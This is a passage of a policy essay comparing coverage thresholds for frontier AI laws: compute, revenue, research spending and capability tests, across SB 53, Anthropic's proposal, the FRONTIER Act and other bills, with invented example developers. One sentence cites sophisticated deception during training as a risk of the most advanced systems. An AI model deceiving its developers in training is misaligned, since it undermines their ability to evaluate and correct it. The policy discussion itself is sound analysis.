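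The paper compares AI developers with banks. American law approves drugs one at a time, which works because what a manufacturer does after shipping a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. It supervises banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A widely used AI model is more like a bank's product, because it constantly faces new attacks and its safety depends on the company that monitors it.

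Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model is a new one. If a law requires a report on each new model, a developer that fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools has to work out whether it must file another. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or offering.

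Much of this supports company-wide duties more than a company-based threshold. A law can use training compute to choose which developers to cover and then regulate everything they do. SB 53 partly works this way, because the framework it requires must cover security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan say such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step. Their narrower argument for changing the threshold itself is that company budgets will remain a good sign of who is at the frontier even as training methods change, and that legislators can follow budgets more easily than technical details.

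### A $1 billion research budget

The paper's sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on AI research aimed at building advanced models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample has no compute test, and the $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

The spending test and a revenue test can give opposite results for the same company. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing meets the spending test but not a revenue test. A software company with $800 million in sales and a $50 million research budget meets the revenue test but not the spending test. The laboratory is much more likely to build a dangerous model, because research money buys the chips, data and researchers that make a model capable. It can also afford to comply, since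 the generous estimate of $5 million a year used earlier for compliance costs would be 0.25% of its research budget.

A spending test also applies sooner. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion in January and budgets $1.5 billion for research that year. The sample statute would cover it immediately because it counts planned spending. Under SB 53, the start-up would have only the basic duties until the year after its sales passed $500 million, which might never happen. A company could keep its official budget at $950 million and then overspend, but the sample statute would cover it the following January.

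Unlike the training-cost tests in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a research-spending test doesn't require anyone to price a particular training run. It counts what the company paid, including salaries and failed experiments. But research spending is harder to measure than revenue, because it has to be separated from the company's other spending. Suppose a company pays $3 billion a year for a data center that it uses both for research and for answering customers' questions. If research takes 30% of the machines' time, the company's research spending is $900 million, which is below the threshold. At 35%, it is $1.05 billion, which is above it. The company's accountants would have some freedom to choose between those figures, and few outsiders could check them.

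Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to update a spending threshold much less often than a compute threshold. They may be right, but AI budgets are not very stable either. Epoch AI projects that the cost of hardware for the largest training runs will triple each year. At that rate, a company that spends $300 million today would pass $1 billion in just over a year. Better algorithms also let other developers reach today's capabilities for less money. A fixed spending threshold therefore tends to cover more companies over time, while also missing more developers who reach a given level of capability for less money.

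### Evasion and missed developers

A developer might divide its research among several companies so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in other fields. Labor law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, bankruptcy courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies, and bank regulators consider common control. Only about five to ten American companies build frontier systems, so an attempt to disguise one of them this way should be fairly obvious.

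This reply is convincing for companies under common ownership. A spending test also handles outsourcing better than a compute test does. If a company pays a foreign contractor to train its model, the contractor performs the operations, but the company still spends the money. Real partnerships between independent companies are harder to cover. If each company spends $700 million on a shared model, rules on common control wouldn't combine their budgets, because neither controls the other.

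The other objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan treat as more serious, is under-inclusion. Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a threshold for the largest developers would not be enough then, but argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would continue to pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training. If only a few firms behind the frontier built the dangerous models, a second entity-based law could cover them.

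If there were too many such firms, governments might have to restrict who could possess or use powerful models. The paper warns that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. It favors investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models. The paper acknowledges having no "very good answer" on how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

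That is a fair reason to have a law for the leaders, but it doesn't solve the follower problem, because a developer only a few months behind them may spend far less than $1 billion a year.

### What "and" and "or" do

A combined threshold joins two or more tests with "and" or "or". Adding a test can only shrink the group of covered developers if they must pass every test ("and"), and can only enlarge it if passing any one test is enough ("or").

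An invented example shows how this affects errors. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly cover 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both tests, joined by "and" | 36% | 1% |
| Both tests, joined by "or" | 4% | 19% |

If each test independently misses 20% of dangerous developers, a law that joins the tests with "and" misses 36% of them (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), while one that uses "or" misses 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The actual gap would be smaller because a company with low sales often has a small budget too, but "and" would still miss more. The choice depends on whether a legislature is more worried about burdening harmless companies, which favors "and", or about missing dangerous ones, which favors "or".

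The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily a developer can avoid the law. If two tests are joined by "and", a developer can escape by getting below whichever threshold is easier, but if they are joined by "or", it must get below both.

The size of each threshold matters as much as whether a developer must meet all of them or only one. A law that required 10^26 operations, $1 billion in research spending and $1 in revenue would have one more required test than California's, but it would cover well-funded laboratories with small sales that California puts in its lower tier.

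### Anthropic's "or"

The transparency framework Anthropic proposed in July 2025 could cover a developer based on either its revenue or its spending. California's legislators took only the revenue test from it.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a broader proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. It would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

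- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The proposal uses the European compute threshold. Its revenue test counts only income from AI, so a conglomerate's grocery sales wouldn't matter, but someone would have to decide how much of an online store's income comes from its AI recommendations. The proposal also covers a laboratory without revenue once it spends enough.

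The proposal has no lower tier. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue, $900 million in research spending and a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have no duties under it, but would have at least the basic duties under SB 53.

Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, protect their whole development environment from theft and sabotage, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and it wants civil penalties to scale with a company's global annual revenue. Such penalties would work badly for companies covered only by the spending test, because a fine set strictly as a percentage of revenue would be zero for a laboratory that sells nothing. Legislators could fix this by setting a minimum fine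 or by basing fines on spending.

Dario Amodei has defended the rules Anthropic supports by saying that they exempt companies with little revenue or little training expenditure. The "or" in the June proposal also limits this defense, because low revenue alone doesn't exempt a developer above 10^25 FLOP. A rival above that threshold with no customers but over $1 billion in annual research spending would have the same duties as Anthropic. Such a company is not a small start-up, but the proposal does burden potential competitors that California law largely exempts.

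### A revenue floor in Congress

The first of two related federal proposals went in the opposite direction. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. For large frontier developers, the revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California.

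The $50 million condition is part of the basic definition, so a laboratory without revenue would not be a frontier developer, whatever it had built. In California the same laboratory has the basic duties, but the draft might have removed even those. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have overridden for three years state laws on how developers build AI models, and Trahan's office said these included the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

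The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The frontier provisions became H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan and four other members. The bill drops the revenue condition from the basic definition and adds a spending test to the higher tiers. Every tier requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

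| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, register, hire an auditor every year and report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
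| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while the verification organization judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. No state law requires anyone to make that judgment. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

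### How the three-year window works

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are totals over 36 months, so they are lower than they seem next to annual figures. The large tier requires an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and the very large tier about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. A laboratory that spends $2 billion evenly over three years never meets Anthropic's test of more than $1 billion a year, but it reaches the Act's spending threshold for the large tier after 18 months.

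The bill also recalculates the totals on the first day of every month, which removes most of the delay in California's test. Suppose a laboratory has already spent $1 billion and trained a frontier model, and its annualized revenue grows from $100 million to $1 billion during its first year of sales. Its cumulative revenue would pass $50 million after about four months. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, if the Act had been law for at least a year. Under SB 53 it would have until the January after next, about a year and a half later. The long window can also keep a developer in a higher tier for up to three years after it cuts its budget.

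The bill counts money that a developer pays or owes for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the developer treats it in its accounts. A developer that buys $1 billion of chips for research would therefore seem to count the full price at once instead of spreading it over the years the chips last. Because security and evaluation count, a developer slightly below $1 billion could stay there by cutting the work the law is meant to encourage. The definition also isn't limited to general-purpose AI, so a car maker that had trained a frontier model would have to include its spending on self-driving cars.

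Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward the totals. The definition of an affiliate covers an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. SB 53's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

### What remains for the smallest tier

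The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than California's SB 53 on frontier developers that have little revenue. It would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and any frontier developer could be fined, while SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or its use inside the company, after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. No revenue or spending test limits this power, which makes sense because a company's sales are irrelevant when its model poses such a risk. But the Secretary would know least about developers in the bottom tier, since they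 wouldn't have to send regular reports on internal use or open their records to an auditor.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, and set each threshold to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, but only Congress could do that. SB 1047 had a similar problem with its dollar figures.

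The choice of thresholds matters more if a federal law replaces state laws than if it adds to them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the bill targets. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $250 million in annual AI spending would have to publish a framework under California law. Under the federal bill, it would have just the basic duties because it would have spent only $750 million in three years.

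### Where the federal bills stand

In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Obernolte told an industry conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena.

The bill was still being rewritten at the end of November. Trahan had released an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive on November 19, but the full text had not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reported that the revisions would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

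If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the next one convenes on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but considers the timing uncertain because a Republican still holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

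Another bill in Congress, with a different test, is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering them to others. Because the revenue must come from the system itself, a new system would seem exempt in its first year, however dangerous it was. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI had not yet released.

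Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies with a market value of $1 billion or more to get congressional approval for a federal charter. A valuation test covers a laboratory as soon as investors expect it to succeed, long before it has customers. It would also cover many companies that only build products on other developers' models.

### Testing for the danger itself

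Compute, revenue and spending are all proxies. A legislature could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. This rule would cover a later developer that achieved such an ability with fewer resources, and it would exempt a large but harmless model. But it has the problems of timing and measurement that led legislators to choose compute, and it gives developers a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities.

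Suppose two laboratories train equally capable models. One spends $3 million on biological tests, finds that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and comes under the law. The other runs no such tests, so it has no finding that would bring it under the law. This gives laboratories a reason not to test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider especially harmful because the public relies on the large developers for most of what it knows about the risks of new models. They add that researchers still disagree about which behaviors are dangerous and how to measure them, so a law would have to settle those disputes before it could apply to anyone. A model's abilities are also hardest to judge during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

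They don't reject capability tests completely, and cautiously suggest that a law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. Anthropic likewise says it may make sense to add a capability threshold later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

The usual solution is a first filter of the kind Heim and Koessler propose, in which a proxy determines which developers must test their models, and the results determine what else those developers must do. A developer above the threshold therefore can't avoid the law by not testing. It can still test poorly, by choosing easy tests or stopping before it finds anything, which is a reason to involve independent evaluators, as both Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act do.

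Someone else has to test the models of developers below the proxy threshold. This is easiest with open-weight models, which a government institute can download and test without the developer's help. By then anyone else can download them too, so the results would come too late to stop a model from spreading, but they could still trigger duties for the developer's next model. Unreleased models are much harder to test, because the government would need access to them and a reason to ask for it.

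### Five developers under every test

The following invented developers show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $20 billion, all from AI | $15 billion | 5 × 10^26 |
| Laboratory without sales | None | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 |
| Mid-sized firm | $200 million, all from AI | $400 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
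| Efficient follower | $100 million, all from AI | $300 million | 6 × 10^24 |
| Conglomerate | $50 billion, of which $20 million from AI | $300 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The results below depend on several assumptions. Each developer has trained one general-purpose model, its revenue and spending include its affiliates, and neither has changed for three years. Each developer makes its model available in the EU, which the laboratory without sales could do for free. Computing costs $2 per chip-hour on the chips from the earlier training-cost example, so the four larger models cost between about $153 million and $694 million to train and the follower's costs about $8 million. The incumbent earned at least $500 million last year from the system built on its model.

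| Test | Incumbent | Laboratory without sales | Mid-sized firm | Efficient follower | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered unless designated | Covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and first RAISE Act (replaced) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Heavier duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered | Heavier duties |
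| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large tier | Not covered | Lower tier | Not covered | Large tier |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Basic duties | Large tier | Not covered | Basic duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

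Every test covers the incumbent, so the choice between them mainly affects other developers, especially the laboratory without sales, which has every duty under some proposals and none under others. Under the FRONTIER Act, the mid-sized firm must hire an auditor but this laboratory need not, even though the laboratory has trained a larger model and spent $6 billion in three years, five times as much as the firm. If the laboratory had sold $51 million of anything during those three years, it would move up a tier. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor, so the revenue condition does little except exempt laboratories that avoid selling.

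Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act's large tier would add the laboratory to the tier, but also every frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, including the conglomerate. Removing the revenue condition would add only the laboratory.

The mid-sized firm's result assumes steady spending. At $400 million a year, it spends $1.2 billion in three years and enters the large tier. If its spending had doubled each year to reach $400 million, the three-year total would be $700 million ($100 million + $200 million + $400 million), and it would have only the basic duties. A three-year total therefore catches slow, sustained spending better than a sudden increase, while an annual figure does the opposite.

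The conglomerate's duties depend on which revenue a law counts. Its total sales place it under the heavier duties in SB 53, but Anthropic's proposal excludes the sales that put it there. Under the FRONTIER Act's spending test, the conglomerate has spent $900 million over three years, and spending about $34 million more a year would move it into the large tier.

The efficient follower escapes every test, and would do so even with higher sales. If it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample would cover it, because only that test sets no threshold for compute or training cost. That could matter for a rich company with efficient models, such as Alibaba. With a budget of $300 million, the follower comes under a law only if the European Commission designates its model or a legislature adopts a capability test, and either would require someone to discover what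 the model can do.
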